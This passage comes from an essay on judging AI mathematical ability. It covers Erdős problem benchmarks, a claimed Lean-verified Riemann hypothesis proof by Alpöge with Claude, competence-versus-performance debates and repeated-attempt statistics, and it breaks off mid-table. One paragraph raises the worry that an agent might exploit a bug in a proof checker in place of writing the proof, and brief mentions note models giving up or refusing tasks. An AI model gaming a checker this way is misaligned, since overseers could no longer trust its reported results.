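| Aletheia | 700 marked open on Bloom's site | new solutions to the intended question | 0.7% |
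| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | formal proof or disproof, variants included | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 Erdős conjectures picked as hard and interesting | formal proof or disproof for at most $300 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October model | about 4,000 | solution or progress | 9% |

We can't rank the systems by these figures, because the problems and the standards changed along with the models. Astra's 3% is arguably more impressive than the 2.5% above it, since Bloom chose the 68 problems so that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% unfavorably with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard, so the comparison doesn't show that the model got worse or that anyone exaggerated.

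Unlike Aletheia, the October model probably wasn't mostly solving neglected problems. Leech and colleagues found that it had apparently solved 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI had tried all 500, that would be 18%, twice the overall rate, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher still. The ranking may be poor, but if it is even roughly right, well-known problems were no less likely to be solved.

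The 9% is an average over problems with very different chances of success. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts at their 68 conjectures, often with more money, and it eventually settled five. It succeeded on number 74 in all six attempts, number 126 in all four, number 1 in two out of four, and two others in one out of three. Number 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

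Astra made two to five full attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 in total, and all of them failed. If such attempts succeeded even 2% of the time on average, the chance of 172 failures would be only about 3%. The whole exercise cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Making more attempts did produce more solutions, but for most of these conjectures, a mathematician who paid for a second or third attempt would not have got a solution.

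## Proofs found with an expert's guidance

Besides repeating attempts, an expert can get more out of a model by suggesting approaches and steering it away from bad ones. The most famous AI result so far came this way. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A guided success like this is harder to interpret, because some of the ability behind it was Alpöge's.

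### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have real part exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, the standard estimate of the number of primes below one trillion is too high by about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the size, which is one million when the size is one trillion. OpenAI's October result, which ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8, gives a far weaker guarantee.

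*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent map of the argument, divides it into three stages. The first and hardest shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit barely larger than √x, throughout ranges that start arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would make the sums exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros, which come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left. The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis, which controls, for example, how evenly the primes divide among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

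### Where Claude went ahead

Alpöge described the work in a four-page letter. According to a passage quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), as a student he had secretly planned to take on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that both worked in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work to the right setting for combining them in the real one. From then on, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

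He gave one example and said there were tens. The proof is derived from an argument by Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting a root of multiplicity m as m roots. If it has a root of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. A polynomial whose roots each repeat many times therefore gives a good upper limit on the number of points.

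Repeated roots depend on differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For sums over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The finished proof contains chains of about that length, but the code doesn't show who proposed them.

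The evidence for that is Alpöge's word. He works for the company that sells Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it, though any mathematician would also have a strong reason to claim credit for this proof. His letter also isn't entirely literal. In it, he gave the written version's length of over 250,000 pages as the reason for not publishing it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

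The letter's timeline also suggests a third contributor, a model from rival OpenAI. The timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts and made an announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on November 16 with the generalized hypothesis. So the decisive work took about six weeks and may have built on a result from OpenAI's model.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus objected to the view that AI had solved the problem alone, and Alpöge's own account supports him. Marcus also thought that current AI could not have solved it alone, a stronger claim that nobody has reported testing on the model Alpöge used.

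### The same problem without a guide

The nearest thing to a test was in August, when a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the related question of what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed along the way and had 60 copies of itself check the work. The people involved did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going".

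James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. But he saw no way to get from such methods to the hypothesis itself.

Claude switched to an easier question when it had only encouragement, but solved the original one with Alpöge's guidance. This suggests his guidance mattered a great deal, but the model may also have improved between August and the fall, OpenAI's October announcement came in between, and the two efforts may have used very different amounts of computing. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge has perhaps done more than any other individual to get new theorems out of AI. He couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing, "but surely some of both?"

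A better experiment would give one copy of a model only the problem, and another copy the problem plus only the two ideas that Alpöge started from. The model would have to be trained before November 20, since later models' training data may include the proof.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Guided work was common well before the Riemann proof. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, using data up to June 2026. The register listed 116 problems as human–AI collaborations with "significant" human involvement, and 57 as work by AI alone with no comparable earlier result. These aren't counts of solutions, because the register includes full, partial and incorrect results.

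In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published slightly faster methods for two standard problems in computer science. These were 3SUM, which is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Many results in the field had rested on the assumption that no such improvement was possible. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. They contributed mostly after the discovery, rather than mostly before it as Alpöge did.

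Two results from December appear to differ in how much people guided the work. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and the company's researchers confirmed it. But the signature is weak evidence of how independently the model worked, because a model can write a whole paper after people have chosen its problem and discarded its failed attempts.

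### How much each kind of help matters

Choosing the problem contributes nothing to the proof, so it takes little credit away from the model. But if people choose problems that they expect to suit the model, its success is weaker evidence that it can solve others. That objection is weak for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Experts didn't think it was easy for AI, either. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

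Proposing the approach is the kind of guidance that most reduces what a proof shows about the model's ability. If a mathematician supplies the key idea, the model's success shows that it could finish the proof from there, but not that it would have found the idea. How much this matters depends on how much work remained. A list of 50 lemmas to prove in order leaves the model far less to do than a suggestion to combine two methods from a toy problem. Alpöge wrote that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined as a student, so the model still had a great deal to do after his suggestion.

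An expert can greatly improve a model's chance of finding a proof just by rejecting bad lines of reasoning. Suppose a proof requires ten choices between two directions, and the model can never tell which direction is better. Alone, it would make all ten choices correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. With an expert who recognizes every wrong turn, it would succeed every time. That success would be good evidence that the model can carry out every step, but very poor evidence of how reliable it is alone. A company could also replace the expert with a few thousand attempts, as long as a program like Lean could identify the one that worked.

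Some steering contains no mathematics. When Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for flaws in a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, their prompts mostly kept it working on the problem. Willison (2026) reproduces several. In one, the researchers complain that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and in another they refuse to let Claude change the target. Anyone could have sent these messages, so they hardly weaken the evidence of what Claude could do. They also suggest that models without such prompts sometimes fail because they give up early, as Chan suspected they did on the taller Towers of Hanoi. Encouragement isn't always enough, though, since it did not keep Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis in August.

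Checking helps a model find a proof only if the model receives the result in time to use it. A referee who reads the finished proof can judge whether the model succeeded, but comes too late to help. An expert who points out a mistake halfway through does help, but if Lean catches the mistake instead, no human ability is involved.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof after the model had found it, so their changes don't make the model's discovery less impressive, though they deserve credit for the improvements they added. A rewrite can be misleading if someone repairs a gap without disclosing it, because the published proof is then better than the one the model produced.

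Even a heavily steered result is some evidence of a model's ability, provided that the guide doesn't know the answer. A teacher who knows the solution can lead a student to it with hints, and the student's success then shows little. Alpöge had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to hint at, so anything in the proof that he didn't bring to it must have come from Claude or from their work together. Ken Ono's session with o4-mini in Berkeley better showed what a model could do alone, since he posed a problem and watched, but the problem was far smaller.

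### What the Lean check settled

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had vetted. This rules out the kind of misstatement that would make Fermat's Last Theorem trivially false.
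- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checkers are ordinary programs and others got the same results.

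The community used several checkers because any one of them could have a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone told it to, but he built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

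All this establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A Lean check does not always establish that a paper published alongside the code is correct. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a check of the Lean proof is little evidence that the written proof is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

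The check also can't show who had the ideas. The same code would pass if Alpöge had dictated every lemma or if Claude had worked alone. Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing a history of the human interventions, including who chose among the possible directions and who made corrections. A few lines of a letter are a poor substitute for that history. The length of the code doesn't show how difficult the ideas are, either. Alpöge said most of it was probably unnecessary, and within five days of the release there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks.

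A correct proof also doesn't show how often the same method fails. Jiang and colleagues want researchers to report every target they attempted and every approach they abandoned, but no such record exists for experts who guide models through famous problems. Alpöge is known for this work because he succeeded, and other experts may have spent just as long with a model on a famous problem and failed. A mathematician deciding whether to spend six weeks that way would need to know how many experts had tried it without success.

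## Whether failure shows that an ability is missing

Claude gave up on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but within three months it had helped Alpöge prove it. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence of what Claude could do with a guide. Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about how to interpret such failures long before language models existed.

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Most English speakers lose track of the sentence "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", although they have no trouble with "The rat the cat chased was old", which uses the same rule. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the cat chased the rat, the rat ate the cheese, and the cheese was old. So they know the grammar,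 but the longer sentence overloads their memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts this kind of failure with that of an English speaker who hears Mandarin. That listener lacks the knowledge to understand it, even with time and a pencil.

### Fair comparisons

Firestone argues that anyone comparing people with machines should take this distinction as seriously as researchers who study infants do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

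The machines Firestone discusses are programs that label images, and some of their strangest mistakes look less strange when people and programs are tested under similar conditions. One program called a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Other programs mistook a cat for a dog after changes to the picture too small for people to see. Researchers then put a model of the human retina in front of the programs, and the changes that still fooled the programs also made people see a dog, at least at a glance.

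Testing under equal conditions can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Image programs also had trouble judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best program was still close to chance after a million. There were only two possible answers, and the shapes were easy to see, so Firestone concludes that those programs probably lacked the ability.

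A child solving the Tower of Hanoi can see where the disks are and notice a wrong move at once. The models in Apple's puzzle study had to work out the position from their own list of moves. A fairer comparison would have people write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without the puzzle in front of them, or show the model the position after every move. MAKER did nearly the second of these, and its small model finished a million moves without a mistake.

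### Causes outside the ability

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) criticizes researchers for applying Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model lacks competence despite a good score, but seldom that it has competence despite a bad one.

A test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. When researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, the models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. A model can evidently follow a rule of grammar in its own text and still have trouble answering questions about that rule.

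A study of nested sentences had a similar flaw. People did better than models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A model can also fail because it has too little computing time, as when it has too few tokens for its working, or because one process inside it interferes with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn a general method and still give wrong answers because answers they memorized earlier interfere with it. The reworded puzzles may be a similar case, in which the famous solution interferes with the easy one. One could object that a competence so easily disrupted is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general method exists and that researchers can isolate it. This reply is good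 for small networks whose internal workings researchers have analyzed, but much weaker for o1 and the trivial puzzles, where the evidence comes from the model's answers rather than its internal workings.

The harder problem is deciding which causes of failure lie outside an ability. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at what produces the successes. If the part of the system that causes a failure plays no role in the successes, the failure doesn't count against the ability.

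When this rule is applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the conclusion depends on the ability in question. A model that correctly lists the 31 moves for five disks has to keep track of the disks throughout, so losing track of eight disks is a failure of the same ability. But it can write a program for the puzzle without tracking any disks, so losing track is not evidence that it doesn't know the method.

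### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task, whether or not it has intentions.

They suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when the researcher changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same otherwise. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer for 24 and 34, but the same answer if the question uses "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would get the original sum right but fail the test. To assess an ability, researchers discard the outputs that aren't attempts and check whether the rest reliably succeed under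 at least one of the conditions they tried.

When Claude Opus 4 refuses to write out the moves for ten disks, it is clearly not attempting the puzzle. It is harder to tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hasty, incorrect lists are attempts. A researcher could test this by changing the target peg, which should change the list if the attempt is genuine, and then by calling the disks "rings", which should not. But even a genuine attempt at a thousand moves would rarely produce the same list twice, so the researcher would have to turn off random sampling or compare only the opening moves.

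If the hasty lists failed this test, they wouldn't be evidence either way on whether Claude could list the moves for ten disks. The failures at seven and eight disks would still count as evidence against the ability, since Chan saw Claude give up only at nine disks or more. MAKER's success doesn't change that, because Harding and Sharadin treat a model inside an elaborate harness as a new model, so the ability to complete a million moves belongs to the model and harness together.

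They leave open how reliable a model has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as practically impossible for a model if the model's success rate is below a threshold close to zero, and as dependably solved if the rate is above a higher threshold. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% on eight disks would fall between the two unless the higher threshold were very low, so it is misleading to say either that DeepSeek-R1 can solve the puzzle or that it can't.

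A high threshold for success makes sense for a puzzle with a known method but not for research. OpenAI's October model made progress on only 9% of about 4,000 open problems, but a mathematician with that record would be famous. Harding and Sharadin allow the threshold to vary with the ability.

### The case for taking the failures at face value

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training data and break down outside it. On this view, people who see a model solve the Tower of Hanoi with four disks can easily conclude, wrongly, that it has found the general solution. In an earlier post, *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus noted that performance often collapses as problems grow, citing tests of o1 by a team led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University.

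The best evidence that failure shows a missing ability is that the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that all the models had to do was follow the steps. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks requires no new ideas beyond those needed for three, so a reasoner who understands the rule should be able to keep applying it.

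Kambhampati offers a single explanation for the successes and the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks they probably don't learn the algorithm most of the time, but see enough examples of its steps to imitate them. The imitation fails when a task needs more steps than training prepared them for, a limit known as the inference horizon. Mathematics and programming suit them because automatic checks on the answers provide a clear training signal.

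This explanation fits the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but so does an accumulation of small slips. The trivial versions of famous puzzles are better evidence for Marcus and Kambhampati's view. They are too short for slips to accumulate, yet o1 often answered them with the solution to the famous version.

Kambhampati's research also weakens one of Apple's arguments. Mirzadeh had cited the models' thoughts as evidence that their process was "not logical and intelligent". But Kambhampati's group found that replacing a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task, and researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could also take the place of working. So a model's working, whether sensible or muddled, is poor evidence of whether it reasoned its way to the answer.

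Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier results came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this. Kambhampati accepts that the models get results, and said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance proof. But approximate retrieval can explain those results only if there are others it rules out. If it can also produce a group unlike any that mathematicians had examined, such as the non-sofic group Astra constructed, it is hard to think of a success that would count against it.

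### People fail at it too

Many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Marcus calls this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument, and gives two answers.

Marcus argues that people invented computers precisely because people are bad at long, tedious calculations. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal for AGI, but a system can fall short of it and still reason as well as a person. Willison, who read Marcus's later defense of the paper, cared only whether language models were useful, not whether they are the "road to AGI".

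Marcus also answers that people often fail because they lack memory, and that a model with gigabytes of it shouldn't fail for that reason. A model has a perfect record of its moves while they remain in its context, but so does a person who writes them down. Both still have to work out from that record where the disks are after a few hundred moves.

Mirzadeh instead replied that the Apple team's complaint was about how the models fail, particularly that they did no better when given the algorithm. Mirzadeh said the team never argued that models lack intelligence because they have limits and people don't. This defense is better than either of Marcus's, but it would be stronger if people given the same instructions did improve.

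The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence, and warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that this can spoil comparisons of people with AI. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, asks whether it is fair to ignore people's slips when judging their competence but count a model's. One could ignore both or count both, but someone who counts only the model's slips will find a difference even if there is none.

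### General claims from toy puzzles

In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, posted on LessWrong in June 2025, Chan places the Apple paper in a sixty-year tradition in which critics concede that neural networks do impressive things, show that they fail in some simple setting, and conclude that the impressive results are an illusion. In the late 1960s, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer cannot compute "one or the other but not both", although networks with more layers can.

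Chan's main objection is that such arguments treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving equations, and mathematicians rely heavily on intuition. A learner may begin by memorizing examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb and later deeper ones. One puzzle can't establish how far those rules extend, which is what matters on this view. Chan therefore wants to count other evidence too, such as the models' ability to explain the Tower of Hanoi and write a program for it.

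He thinks a good critique should rest on a strong empirical trend or an applicable theorem, explain why the limit matters for what models already do well, and give a reason to expect the limit to last. He thinks models' sensitivity to wording and their unreliability are better candidates for a basic limit than their failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

These demands are reasonable for the claim that language models will *never* reason, but too strict for a claim about a particular model. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer networks. The Apple study may likewise be right that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't list the moves for eight disks, even if that result is little evidence about later models or about mathematics. Chan's warning also applies to successes, since solving a few hard problems doesn't show that a model can reason about everything else.

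### Success without the ability

A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorized the answer for every vase in the test, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules failed.

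A model can also gain from a leaked test without memorizing any answers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that example problems can teach it patterns specific to the test, which raise its score without improving its general reasoning.

A model that succeeds by an unusual method can still have the ability in question. In a 2024 version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorized sums can't add, because the table is useless for a new sum. But a model with a general method can add, even if no person would add that way.

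Two safeguards make mathematical successes harder to explain away: problems with no published solution, and proofs that experts or a computer have checked.

| Other explanation for a success | Ruled out if no solution is published? | Ruled out if the proof is checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized solution to the same problem | yes | no |
| Lucky guess at the final answer | no | yes |
| Numerical shortcut that skips the proof | no | yes |
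| Published argument adapted to a new problem | no | no |
| Key idea from a human guide | no | no |
| One lucky attempt among many | no | no |

Memorization can be ruled out only if nobody has published a solution. Erdős problem 397, for example, was considered open even though it had appeared in a 2012 selection test. Random guessing is easier to rule out, because a model that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular 100-token proof.

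The explanations that neither safeguard rules out reduce what a success shows, but a success still shows some ability under each of them. When three systems in the First Proof test adapted Schwartz's published proof about Möbius bands, they showed that they could recognize a useful argument and make it work in a new setting. Mathematicians do this all the time, and it is a real ability, though a narrower one than inventing the argument. A lucky attempt still produces a valid proof, and the luck affects only how often one should expect another. Of these explanations, help from a guide can most reduce the credit a system deserves.

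### When to excuse a failure

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns of two opposite errors, either of which can make evidence irrelevant: seeing human abilities in a model too readily, and dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it the way a human would.

If every failure can be blamed on the test conditions, no result can show that a model lacks an ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition is open to this problem because it requires a model to succeed under only one set of conditions. Researchers can't test every set of conditions, so a model's defenders can always suggest another prompt, a larger token budget or a better harness.

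Treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing is also a mistake. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the wording may have been ambiguous or software may have misread the answer. If one failure were proof, we would have to conclude that people who couldn't follow the sentence about the cheese don't know English grammar, and that Chan, who doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without an error, can't reason.

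A good explanation for why a model failed despite having the ability gives a cause that researchers can remove without supplying that ability. If the explanation is right, the model should then succeed. The claim that models ran out of space for their answers on the Tower of Hanoi fails this test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks when each answer was short. The claim that long sequences caused the failures holds up better, since MAKER removed the long history and its model made the moves correctly. But MAKER also supplied the strategy, so its result can't excuse a failure to find one. Failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution need no such test, because no solver could have succeeded.

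Failure on the 2024 question about how many sisters Alice's brother has is much harder to explain without a missing ability. The problem is only two short sentences long, and models that never solved it nearly always did the same addition correctly when asked how many girls were in the family. Their failure is good evidence that they couldn't reliably work out the family relationships from the brother's perspective.

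## How to weigh a mixed record

Most evidence about AI is harder to interpret than the results on the question about Alice's brother. The system, the task, the help given, the choice of problems and the grading all differ across the seven results below.

| System and date | Task | Tools and attempts | Who chose the problems | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2025 | Listing every move of the Tower of Hanoi | No tools; 25 trials per size | Apple's researchers, who enlarged the puzzle until models failed | A program; one illegal move failed the list | Began to fail at seven or eight disks |
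| gpt-4.1-mini in the MAKER harness, 2025 | The same puzzle with 20 disks | Strategy supplied; one request per move, with votes | The researchers | Every move had to be right | 1,048,575 moves without a mistake |
| o3, 2025 | 97 famous puzzles made trivial | No warning that the puzzle had changed | Researchers, who looked for edits that large models got wrong | Correct answer | 74% |
| o4-mini, May 2025 | New research-level problems in Berkeley | Web search and code | Mathematicians looking for failures | Final answer only | Ten failures; number of successes unknown |
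| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June 2026 | Ten unpublished research problems | One prompt per problem, no human help | Mathematicians; other models had failed all ten | Two or three expert referees per proof | 5 of 10 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Mostly one prompt each | OpenAI | OpenAI's own count; Lean code for about 45% of the manuscripts | Solution or progress on 372 |
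| Claude with Levent Alpöge, November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | Weeks of expert guidance | Alpöge, though the problem had been famous since 1859 | A complete Lean proof that several programs checked | Proved |

### Which differences go with success

The newest systems did best, but age can't be the whole explanation, since MAKER used a small model to solve a far taller Tower of Hanoi than the reasoning models Apple tested could.

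How hard people find a task is a poor guide too, as ChatGPT's success on the lattice problem and failure on the geometry problem showed.

AI models have both succeeded and failed under strict grading. Having a chance to find and fix mistakes before grading seems to matter more. Claude and Alpöge had that chance, but the models in Apple's study did not. An outside checker isn't essential, though, since ChatGPT's answers to five First Proof problems passed without one.

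Tools mattered less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games without relying on programs it had written for them. Letting a model write out its working mattered a great deal. Sinha and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of their running sum when it had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100.

Choosing problems because models fail them lowers the scores, but one of the rules in Berkeley probably helped o4-mini. According to Asok, the solution to any computationally intensive problem had to include scripts that find the answer in under an hour on standard hardware. That rule favors problems that a model with a code tool can finish over problems that require a new concept.

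Seven results are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate all these factors. Comparisons that kept the model the same and changed one main factor give better evidence.

| Model and task | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, famous puzzles | A few words, which made the puzzles trivial | 87% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Tower of Hanoi | Writing a program instead of listing the moves | Failed at 8 disks | Succeeded at 15 |
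| GPT-5.2, Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each color | A harness that looks several moves ahead at disputed points | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort | Keeping its reasoning between moves | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each change is large enough to reverse a headline, and none of them required a better model.

### How one system earns both headlines

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. Someone who watches a single attempt will probably see it fail. A company that makes 50 attempts and has a reliable checker will get a solution about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

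Suppose also that the system gets 99.9% of the steps right in a routine task. If it can't correct its errors, it will complete 1,000 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 3,000 steps about 5% of the time.

| Task | One attempt | Five attempts and a reliable checker | 50 attempts and a reliable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 1,000 easy steps | 37% | 90% | nearly 100% |
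| 3,000 easy steps | 5% | 23% | 92% |

The system has the same success rate on the hard problem and the 3,000 easy steps under equal conditions. If it had 50 attempts at the hard problem and one at the easy steps, a newspaper would report that it was brilliant but couldn't follow simple instructions. With the attempts reversed, the newspaper would call it diligent but without ideas. The contrast in either story would come entirely from the number of attempts.

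A difficulty setting can have the same effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire on the base setting but 17% on the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and real results can differ greatly from what it predicts. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, it would have solved about 96% in four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% in four.

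The extra attempts thus made up for about 93% of Astra's first-time failures and only 29% of Sol's. Failing once was mostly bad luck for Astra, but for Sol it usually meant that the next three attempts would fail too. A single-attempt score alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

The checker matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate, it will accept 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 34% of the time. More attempts don't raise that percentage. Experts graded 200 answers from Google DeepMind's Aletheia and found 63 correct, a similarly low rate.

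### What a selected success shows

Suppose two AI systems each try 4,000 open problems. The weak one has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, and the strong one has a 10% chance. The weak system will solve at least one problem about 98% of the time (1 − 0.999^4,000), and the strong one almost always will. A company with either system can therefore expect to announce that its AI has solved an open problem.

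The table shows how much each announcement should change the mind of someone who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be weak or strong. The last column is the chance for the strong system divided by the sum of both chances.

| What the company reports | Chance if weak | Chance if strong | Probability that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
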